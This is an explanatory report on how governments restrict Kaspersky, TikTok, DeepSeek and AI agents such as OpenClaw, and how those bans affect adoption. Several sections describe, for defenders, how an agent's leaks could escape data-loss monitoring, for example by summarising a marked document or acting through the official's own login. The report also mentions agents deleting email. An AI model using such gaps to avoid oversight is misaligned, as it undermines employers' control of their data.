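The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian networks, blocks ChatGPT for its staff by default, but its acting head in 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, had permission to use the public version. That summer he uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "For Official Use Only", and CISA's automated sensors flagged several uploads in August, according to Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices*. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the alerts led Homeland Security to review whether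 he had exposed government information. Politico made the incident public on 27 January 2026, citing four officials.

CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, gave a different timeline, saying that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees. Her statement contradicts the officials' timeline. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal After Bypassing Own Agency's* treats it as disproof, but both accounts could be right if the sensors, or the people reading their output, flagged July's uploads late. The exception she described does undercut the headline's claim that he bypassed his agency's security.

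In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what limits came with the exception, what guidance Gottumukkala had received, what the review found and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to delete the files. An exception that allowed ChatGPT only for public material would have been harmless, and the software could have enforced it by blocking marked files while leaving the site open. Instead, the sensors detected the uploads after the documents had already gone to ChatGPT.

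Gottumukkala moved to a post at Homeland Security headquarters later that month, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the uploads caused the move.

Data-loss software would have more trouble detecting a leak by an agent. Uploading a marked file to a chatbot's website is unusual, but an agent that handles an official's correspondence sends email from the office's own mail server, as the official does all day. The agent may also summarize a document instead of attaching it, and the summary may not carry the document's marking. Software that checks for unfamiliar recipients or an unusual volume of mail is more likely to detect the leak, but it would also raise more false alarms.

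### Removing it

Deleting a program doesn't always remove everything it left behind. At the 2017 hearing, Representative Clay Higgins cited an expert who recommended uninstalling Kaspersky at once and later replacing the hard drive. NASA's chief information officer, Renee Wynn, would say only that cybersecurity is never a "100 percent deal".

The most important things an agent leaves behind are outside the computer. After removing the agent, the IT department also has to revoke the agent's keys to other services and undo anything lasting the agent set up, such as a mail-forwarding rule.

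Software built into other products is harder to remove. In May 2018, The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* reported that officials were finding Kaspersky code in routers and firewalls, and that Congress had provided no money to replace them. Homeland Security maintained that by 9 April 2018 every agency had either confirmed that it had no Kaspersky software or acted to remove it. The Washington Times (2018) reported from a Senate hearing that contractors were still working to remove theirs that May.

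Brewster (2019) reports in *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* that the security company Expanse found traffic between Kaspersky's servers and at least two military networks, eight other government networks and those of 14 defense contractors. Expanse thought some employees might have brought the software in themselves, but that much of it was inside equipment from other companies.

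The government's claim and Expanse's finding are partly compatible. An agency can truthfully report that it has deleted every program called Kaspersky while still owning a firewall that contains Kaspersky's code. But the department also told Brewster that agencies had removed Kaspersky from third-party technology, which is hard to reconcile with the traffic.

The 2024 ban on sales had a similar aftermath. The security firm Bitsight found that about 40 percent of American organizations that had used Kaspersky before the September deadline were still contacting its update servers afterwards, including 19 government institutions, according to it-daily's *Kaspersky products still in use in the USA despite ban*. Most of these organizations probably broke no rule, because the Commerce Department's ban carried no penalty for users, but a government body subject to the 2018 statute would have been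 violating it.

Both studies were possible because antivirus software regularly contacts its maker. A downloaded DeepSeek model doesn't have to contact DeepSeek, so researchers can check compliance with the 2026 removal order this way only for products that use the company's online service.

### Exceptions and discipline

Auditors need a record of each exception to distinguish authorized use of a barred product from a violation. The record shows who may use the product, for what purpose, until when and with which safeguards.

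The IRS's investigators, for example, had neither blocked TikTok nor requested the law enforcement exception by August 2023, although the deadline was the end of March. They argued that the 900 employees needed no exception because their software never connected IRS computers to TikTok directly. For the phones, the IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to block the site and promised a process for limited exceptions by January 2024. The auditors pointed out that the investigators saw no need for TikTok on their phones. After the audit, the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Bloomberg Law that the exception process with the Treasury "has not yet been resolved".

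Punishment plays little part in these examples. Manfra said in 2017 that Homeland Security had issued six binding directives and taken no enforcement action under any of them, because agencies wanted to comply and those that fell behind needed resources more than "a stick". The six recommendations in the IRS audit concern settings, policies and the exception process, and none calls for disciplining anyone.

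This is sensible for most violations, since users may be tempted to install a banned app if their phone offers it. Discipline is fairer when the employee clearly knew the rule and had to make an effort to break it. With agents, an employer also has to show that a person switched on the function, rather than a default setting or an update.

### Why an agent is harder to find than TikTok

TikTok is one app from one company, with a limited set of web addresses. An agent can take several forms, and each one needs a different control:

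- **A script** is a text file of commands that another program runs. An inventory lists that other program, which programmers often need for legitimate work, and may not list the script. A list of permitted programs can cover scripts if the IT department extends it to them, but this takes constant upkeep in an office that writes its own software.
- **A browser extension** runs inside an approved browser and may be able to read any page the user has open, including webmail. An administrator can restrict extensions to an approved list. An inventory that stops at "Chrome" won't show them.
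- **A feature of the operating system** may arrive with an update. Bayton lists assistants that read the screen, models that run on the phone and functions added by the manufacturer, and each has a separate setting. Some settings are blunt. Blocking screen capture stops Google's Circle to Search, but it also prevents ordinary screenshots and can interfere with remote support.
- **A service running elsewhere**, such as Muse, may leave nothing on an office device to find.

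TikTok's danger also came largely from its access to the phone it was on. It could collect the phone's location and identifiers, and deleting the app stopped the collection. An agent does most of its damage through the accounts it can open. OpenClaw is mainly a risk to the laptop's owner when the laptop has no official files or work login, but if it is connected to a ministry's mailbox, it is a risk to the ministry on any device.

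### Limits on the account

An employer can therefore do more by controlling access to the account. When someone connects an outside service to a work mailbox, the mail system usually shows a consent screen and then gives the service a token, a digital key that works without the person's password. In the usual Microsoft and Google office systems, an administrator can take the decision to connect a service away from employees, and can allow only certain services, approve each request, or let a service read the calendar but not the mail.

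The official with the meeting requests might try to connect Muse to the office mailbox from a personal phone at home. The office's inventory and list of permitted programs don't apply to that phone, and the network filter doesn't detect the traffic, because it passes from the phone to Meta and from Meta to the mail system. The office can block the connection only at the consent screen, and the connection fails if the administrator has disabled that screen.

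Account controls also give the IT department a list of the services that already have tokens, which is the closest thing to an inventory of remote agents. If an agent misbehaves, the administrator can cut off its access by canceling its token, without touching the device it runs on, but can't retrieve copies of mail it has already read.

These limits can miss an agent on an office computer, which may not need a token because it can operate the browser or mail program in which the official is already logged in. The agent's actions then appear in the mail system as the official's own, so device controls are still necessary. The two kinds of control reinforce each other if the mail system accepts logins only from managed devices, because a local agent then has to be on a machine where the employer decides what may run.

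Permissions are also broader than individual tasks. A scheduling tool and a general-purpose agent may both request access to the whole mailbox, so an administrator still has to judge the product making the request.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation combines several of these ideas. Its staff may use AI for work only on managed devices and with listed tools. They must register with their work email addresses so that the ministry can see what they use and investigate if necessary. Only Microsoft's Copilot may receive information that isn't already public, because it runs inside the ministry's own Microsoft system. The policy allows automation, including scheduling appointments, with listed tools that have sufficient agreements and protections. The ministry has also approved Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. An official could probably have an agent answer meeting requests, but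 only one that the ministry's administrators can see and restrict.

### Four levers on personal devices

An employer's restrictions can reach an employee's own phone in four ways: through conditions for joining the network, a managed work area on the phone, contract terms, and advice.

**Network conditions** are the simplest legally, because the employer owns the network and can refuse anyone a connection. It can also filter a phone's traffic, but only while the phone is connected, and the filter can't detect which apps are installed. Filtering therefore can't verify compliance with the Chinese notices, which reportedly barred some staff from having OpenClaw on phones that use their employer's network. The employer would have to inspect the phone or have the owner enroll it in device management.

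**A managed work area** is a separate compartment with its own apps and files, which Android calls a work profile. The employer controls this compartment but can't manage the personal side, where the owner may still install ChatGPT. Bayton explains that a personal app can't read the work contacts, calendar or files if the administrator keeps the default blocks on copying and sharing between the two sides. This protects both privacy and official data, and makes a ban on private apps mostly unnecessary. It doesn't protect against an agent on a remote server that has a token for the work account. If the employer owns the phone and allows private use, it can also block apps on the personal side by name, but it has to keep adding new names.

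**Contract terms** can cover a whole phone, because the owner or the owner's employer has agreed to them. The clause that keeps TikTok off phones used on US federal contracts works this way, but only if someone puts it in the contract. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying With the 90- and* (2024) examined 216 IRS contract actions from summer 2023 and found that 118 lacked the clause. It was missing from 68 of 163 contracts and solicitations and from 50 of 53 contract extensions. Officials agreed that 98 of the 118 should have had it and blamed the timing of the new rule or mistakes by contracting officers. IRS guidelines required a second review of four of the contracts because each was worth more than $10 million, but the reviewers missed the omission too. These figures cover the rule's first eleven weeks, so compliance may have improved since, and they don't measure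 whether anyone deleted TikTok.

Privacy is a bigger concern when an agency sets terms for its own staff. An IRS program let about 770 people use their own phones for work. The White House budget office told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that the TikTok guidance applied to any device used to perform an agency's work, so the program's policies had to change. The IRS replied that the guidance never mentioned personal phones, and that the agency could not dictate what people did on them, or enforce such rules, "without violating constitutional rights".

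The IRS didn't specify which rights. It most likely meant the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, which also applies when the government is the employer. That would be a serious objection to searching employees' phones. It is a much weaker objection to a condition for joining a voluntary program, since someone who wants to keep TikTok can leave the program. It is weaker still as an objection to telling participants that the ban applies to them, which the auditors had found the IRS wasn't doing. The IRS eventually agreed to consult the budget office by October 2024. An undated listing of the audit, TIGTA's *Internal Revenue Service Not Fully Complying No TikTok Government Devices*, still shows that recommendation as open. The budget office withdrew the guidance in August 2026.

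Arguably, an employer can attach conditions to work done on a private phone but has little right to look through the rest of it. Even a list of someone's apps can reveal an illness, a religion or a search for another job. In the European Union, data protection law requires an employer to have a legal basis for collecting such information. Account permissions avoid most of this problem because the employer examines only its own account.

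**Advice** can cover every device, but nobody has to follow it. It suits the European Parliament's elected members, whom the IT department doesn't employ. The reported ban on OpenClaw for relatives of Chinese military personnel would probably work like advice unless the authorities were willing to hold the service member responsible.

People also use their own phones for work when the official one can't do the job, and an employer can't fix that with a stricter rule about personal phones. A June 2026 inspector general's report on the US Secret Service described a culture of using personal devices even in protective operations, according to FedScoop (2026). MeriTalk attributes this to government-issued phones lacking security apps required for missions overseas.

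Most of the restrictions on software and AI tools described so far stop at official devices, or reach personal ones by a single lever:

| Measure | Official devices | Personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US agencies, 2017 | Search and removal | No lever |
| TikTok, US agencies, 2023 to 2026 | Removal and blocked traffic | Program terms for phones used for work, according to the budget office; the IRS disagreed |
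| TikTok, US contractors, 2023 | Barred on equipment used for the contract | Contract terms, for phones used on the contract |
| TikTok, European Commission, 2023 | Suspended | Managed access, for enrolled phones |
| TikTok, Canada and UK, 2023 | Removal or ban | No lever |
| TikTok, Texas public universities | Blocked | Network condition, on campus |
| WhatsApp, WeChat and Google Drive, Hong Kong, 2024 | Barred from most work computers | No lever; staff may use their own devices |
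| DeepSeek, Virginia, 2025 | Barred | Network condition, on state wireless networks |
| DeepSeek, US civilian agencies, 2026 | Purchase ban and removal | No lever |
| Claude, Pentagon, 2026 | Removal within 180 days | None stated |
| OpenClaw, Chinese state bodies, 2026 | Barred, or allowed with approval | Network condition, reportedly, for some staff |
| OpenClaw, Hong Kong, 2026 | Advice against installing it on networked computers | None stated |
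| AI tools, US Senate, 2026 | Approved list | No published rule |
| Built-in AI features, European Parliament, 2026 | Switched off | Advice |
| ChatGPT and Claude, Swedish Government Offices, 2026 | Browser versions blocked | None reported |
| AI tools, New Zealand Ministry for Regulation, 2025 | Approved list and firewall | Staff policy sends AI work to managed devices |
| Personal agents, Singapore, 2026 | No published rule for officials | Advice to ask the employer before connecting a work account |

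## What the restrictions do to adoption

Restrictions on AI agents could change how much public employees use them, how many other people adopt them, and which products everyone chooses. These effects are hard to measure because AI use was already growing fast when the restrictions began. China's AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier, according to QuestMobile figures that TechNode (2026) reported. The number of users therefore grew by about 5 percent a month on average. If the March notices about OpenClaw had driven away 5 percent of users, a month of ordinary growth would have hidden the loss.

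A government employee who can't install an agent at work may give up, switch to an approved tool, or use the agent on a personal phone. The employer's records look the same whether she gave up or used her own phone. Agents can also lose users for reasons unrelated to the restrictions, such as a cheaper rival.

### What public employees report

AI use in government is rising. Gallup found that 17 percent of US public-sector employees used AI in the second quarter of 2023, 28 percent a year later and 43 percent at the end of 2025, according to Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. The last figure includes anyone who used AI at least a few times a year. Only 21 percent used it daily or several times a week.

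Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. The consulting firm EY found that 51 percent of US public-sector employees used an AI tool every day, according to Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks*. In a 2025 Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand civil servants in twelve states, one in four said they used generative AI for work. These gaps probably come from who answered and how the question was worded, so comparing one survey's figure from before a ban with another's from after it would not show the ban's effect.

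Fewer surveys cover unapproved use, in which people use AI tools for work without their employer's permission. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which about 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not sanctioned, compared with 34 percent across all industries. The lower government figure might count against the idea that strict rules mainly drive people to break them, but government staff may also use less AI, and "not sanctioned" can include tools the employer never considered as well as tools it forbade.

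KPMG (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools, while only 22 percent of public bodies had adopted AI. These figures don't measure unauthorized use, because some of those employers may have accepted staff using a public chatbot on public documents.

These surveys were all about AI in general, and most respondents probably had chatbots in mind, so the figures are weak evidence about agents.

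### Whether a block moves use out of sight

In March 2026, after the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on its phones and tablets, Matthew Kilcoyne of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *The European Parliament Should Manage Built-In AI, Not Disable It* that members and staff would move to personal devices and outside apps. He argued that the Parliament couldn't see the risks there, whereas it could have audited those of the built-in features.

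Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,335 public employees in ten countries. Where approved tools and support were poor, 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users reported using personal logins, and 70 percent reported using AI for work tasks without their manager knowing.

These numbers are high, but they don't measure the effect of a ban. An office that forbids nothing can still have poor tools because it never bought any. The percentages also cover only enthusiasts, who are the most likely to find a way around an obstacle. The result is also somewhat circular, because Public First's access score partly depends on whether people use workplace tools or personal ones. Someone with a personal login is more likely to be placed in the low-access group.

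According to Public First's *Methodology*, the company recruited about 300 people per country from online panels whose members volunteer for surveys. It questioned them between 15 November and 5 December 2025, more than two months before the Parliament's decision. Kilcoyne's center commissioned the index, and Google, which sells AI tools to governments, sponsored it. Because of these ties, figures from an independent source would be useful alongside these.

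Another finding in the survey fits Kilcoyne's argument less well. In the low-access group, 33 percent of the people who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. Poor access apparently stops some people from using AI at work and leads others to use their own accounts. A government would need to know how many people respond in each way.

A block can protect the office's files even when it pushes some users to private chatbots. A writing assistant on a work phone has access to official email all day, while a member who turns to a private chatbot exposes only what she pastes in. Even if each person who switched exposed three times as much official text as the built-in feature did, the block would reduce the total as long as fewer than a third of the feature's users switched.

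This reply is stronger for agents, provided the ministry's mail system blocks agents that staff install at home. An official could still forward her mail to a private address, which would be much worse than pasting in one email. If the ministry blocks OpenClaw on its computers but leaves the mail system open to outside services, Kilcoyne is right, because the agent will read the same mailbox from a machine the ministry can't inspect.

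A government could find out which effect is larger by anonymously surveying the same staff before and after a block, along with staff in a similar office that had no block. This was possible in Sweden, where some agencies blocked ChatGPT and Claude while the enforcement authority was still considering a block. For agents, an IT department can also count the outside services connected to work mailboxes before and after the rule. This count doesn't rely on staff answering honestly, but it would miss forwarded mail and agents that work through a browser.

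Kilcoyne also complains that some AI use stops altogether. The Parliament works in 24 languages, and he argues that small delegations with few staff are hurt most by losing AI help with writing and translation. He wants the Parliament to judge each service by existing European security certifications and audits. Such audits are a good way to learn how a supplier stores data, but they help less with the opacity of cloud-based AI processing, which The Next Web reported was among the Parliament's concerns.

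Offering an approved tool should reduce unapproved use, but Forrester notes that some continues even where such tools exist. EY found that 72 percent of federal respondents and 59 percent of state and local respondents had a tool from their agency. Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. In one part of Gallup's data, 65 percent of public employees whose managers supported AI used it frequently, compared with 37 percent of those with little support. (These percentages must describe a narrower group than all public employees, since total use was 78 percent even where support was low.) A manager who never mentions AI may therefore reduce its use about as much as a formal restriction would, without creating a rule that researchers could study.

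### OpenClaw in China after the notices

Investors barely reacted to the Chinese notices. Tencent's shares gave up much of that day's gain, and MiniMax's ended just over 1 percent lower, according to ThePrint, a small loss for a stock that had risen nearly 640 percent since its listing two months earlier. Around the same time, shares in the AI company Zhipu closed almost 13 percent higher on the day it launched AutoClaw, its version of OpenClaw, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions*. Investors apparently expected the public to keep using agents regardless of what state banks told their staff.

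Sellers on Chinese shopping platforms charged 299 yuan (about $44) to uninstall OpenClaw, often at the customer's home. This trade was probably not a response to the notices, since City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) traces the story to a report of 10 March, the day before Bloomberg revealed them. It gives cost as the main reason for removal, followed by security. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it keeps sending the model new pages and results while it works, and the user pays for each token. One programmer in Shenzhen woke up to a bill of 12,000 yuan after someone stole his API key.

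The removal trade also seems to have been tiny. Cao and Jiang report in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that one Shanghai seller had completed just over ten removals, while a Beijing programmer's installation business took 7,000 orders within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. These few removals don't show that people were abandoning OpenClaw.

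Around 20 March, TechCentral was still describing a craze that reached from AI companies to retirees looking for extra income. In the week of 23 to 29 March, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programs to many AI models, rose 34 percent from the week before. Li links the rise to OpenClaw in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*. OpenRouter has customers worldwide, so some of that growth happened outside China, but there is no sign that use collapsed in the two weeks after the notices.

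The decline came later and was worldwide. By the end of August, weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm, a catalog of software packages, had fallen from a peak of more than 1.5 million in mid-March to their level before the craze, according to Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026). OpenClaw gained about 5,900 stars (a kind of bookmark) a day on the code-sharing site GitHub in February and March, but only about 800 a week by late August, when a rival called Hermes Agent was gaining almost 9,000 a week. Huxiu attributes the decline to rivals that are easier to use and to Anthropic's decision in April to stop letting people run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions, which roughly doubled what some of them paid.

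Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, also attributes the Chinese decline to token costs and the difficulty of using the program, but reports that the United States now had more copies of OpenClaw running than China did. In mid-March, the security company SecurityScorecard had counted 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States. Cost and difficulty alone should have reduced use in both countries, and they don't obviously explain why it would fall further in China.

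The notices may account for part of that difference. There are at least three other candidates, though:

- China's lead was new. At the end of January the United States had the most visible installations, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, so the September order was a return to the earlier one. Many Chinese users had joined during a fashion, and people who join that way tend to leave sooner.
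- Chinese users had more local substitutes, some of them built into apps they already had.
- Counts like these usually depend on what researchers can see from the internet. Chinese regulators had told users to take their agents off the public internet, and someone who followed that advice could vanish from the count while using OpenClaw every day.

Estimates of user numbers are even less reliable. *China's OpenClaw craze*, published by the Shanghai university SUFE, gives OpenClaw 20 million monthly users, more than a hundred times the number of copies SecurityScorecard found in the two countries together. One copy can serve several people, and many copies aren't visible from outside, but that hardly explains such a large gap. With figures this far apart, one can reasonably conclude only that the notices didn't stop the craze in March and that cost probably did more than the notices to end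 it.

### Companies that blocked OpenClaw themselves

Private employers had begun restricting OpenClaw a month before the Chinese notices became known. Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun told their staff in early February not to use it. Kakao said its notice, which covered its internal network and work devices, was meant to protect company information. City News Service reports that Samsung and SK did the same. No government ban required these companies to act, but the OECD records both government and corporate warnings in South Korea, so their decisions may not have been wholly independent.

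This makes it harder to attribute low use of agents at work to government restrictions. Many Chinese banks might have kept OpenClaw off their computers without a government notice, as a Korean internet company did, because their security staff had read the same reports of deleted email and stolen keys. The same is probably true of many American employers. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that employees might be fired for using it at some US companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones.

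Kakao later connected PlayMCP, its public platform for AI tools, to OpenClaw so customers' agents could use services such as its calendar and maps. DigitalToday reports that the connection relies on a token that expires after ten minutes, and that users can disconnect the agent from a menu. A company can evidently distrust an agent on its own network and still want its customers to use one, much as China issued notices to state employees while subsidizing startups.

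### Approved and domestic versions

A restriction is most likely to change which product people use when the employer supplies a replacement. Sweden's ministries redirect anyone who opens ChatGPT to Copilot, and Senate staff get free licenses for the tools on their approved list. Almost by definition, such measures move official use to the approved supplier, but they don't necessarily reduce total use. At least one New Zealand ministry restricts its staff to listed tools, yet the country's government agencies more than doubled their AI projects for the second year running, including some that involve agents, according to Digital.govt.nz.

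Governments can also supply the replacement themselves. On 28 April 2026, Australia began an eight-week trial of its own chatbot, GovAI Chat, for up to 5,000 public employees. The Department of Finance allowed them to use it with public and routine official information. For agents, officials mostly depend on vendors' products, such as the Copilot agents that Microsoft sells in its government clouds. Offering a government version does not always protect a vendor from exclusion. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company had built Claude Gov for national security work.

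It is hard to tell whether the notices helped domestic products in China, because companies there were already responding to customer demand. ByteDance and Zhipu launched their versions around 10 March, too early to have built them in response to the notices. Tencent had already made OpenClaw easy to run on its cloud and to control through its messaging app WeChat, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Fortune (2026) noted a report that Tencent was also developing a new agent for the app.

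The versions for employers that came next are more likely to have been shaped by the restrictions. According to headlines collected by the Chinese technology site DoNews, Baidu launched DuMate on 22 March with a sandbox and controls on what the agent may do, and Tencent followed on 2 April with ClawPro, which had several layers of security and limits on token use. These features closely match the regulators' warnings, but any bank or manufacturer would also ask for them, and the token limits address the cost that was driving ordinary users away.

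Domestic agents were not guaranteed to succeed either. Tencent stopped accepting new users for QClaw, its OpenClaw-style consumer agent, on 24 September and will close it on 24 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). Tencent cited business adjustments and is offering users rewards for moving to WorkBuddy, its workplace agent. If Chinese rules had created a protected market for domestic copies of OpenClaw, QClaw should have been one of the main beneficiaries.

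### What happened to Kaspersky and TikTok

The bans on Kaspersky and TikTok have had longer to affect the public. Kaspersky lost very little government business directly. By its own account, federal agencies held licenses worth less than $54,000 when the 2017 directive came out. It lost more business from customers who were free to keep the software. Kaspersky reported that its North American sales fell 8 percent in 2017 and 25 percent in 2018, while its worldwide revenue grew in both years, so a general decline in demand for its products is unlikely to explain the drop.

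The directive can't be the only cause of those losses, however. The retailer Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's products a few days before Homeland Security issued the directive, after months of hearings and news reports about Kaspersky's ties to Russia. Some customers were probably reacting to the same allegations as the government. A ban makes such allegations more credible, since buyers can infer that people with access to secret evidence took them seriously, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the publicity.

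The device bans seemed to have little effect on TikTok's popularity. The company reported 150 million monthly users in the United States in March 2023, a month after the White House ordered the app off federal devices, and 170 million in early 2024. Growth might have been faster without the bans, but most people use TikTok for entertainment on their own phones, and a federal employee who deleted it from a work phone lost very little.

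An agent that a company sells mainly on trust is more like Kaspersky's antivirus software. An employer choosing among several similar agents may avoid one that a government has called a security risk, just as a household could easily buy another antivirus program. This matters more for MiniMax or Anthropic than for OpenClaw, which earns nothing from downloads. Restricting a particular supplier probably does more commercial damage than restricting a function, because a rule against all software that reads internal mail on its own gives buyers no reason to prefer a competitor.

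Personal agents such as Muse resemble TikTok when people use them for personal tasks such as booking restaurants and sorting family photographs. But much of what makes an agent worth paying for depends on access to the user's work calendar and mailbox, which TikTok never needed. A rule that blocks agents from those accounts makes them less useful even on a personal phone. Government restrictions could therefore reduce adoption of agents more than they did TikTok's, especially if private employers copy them.
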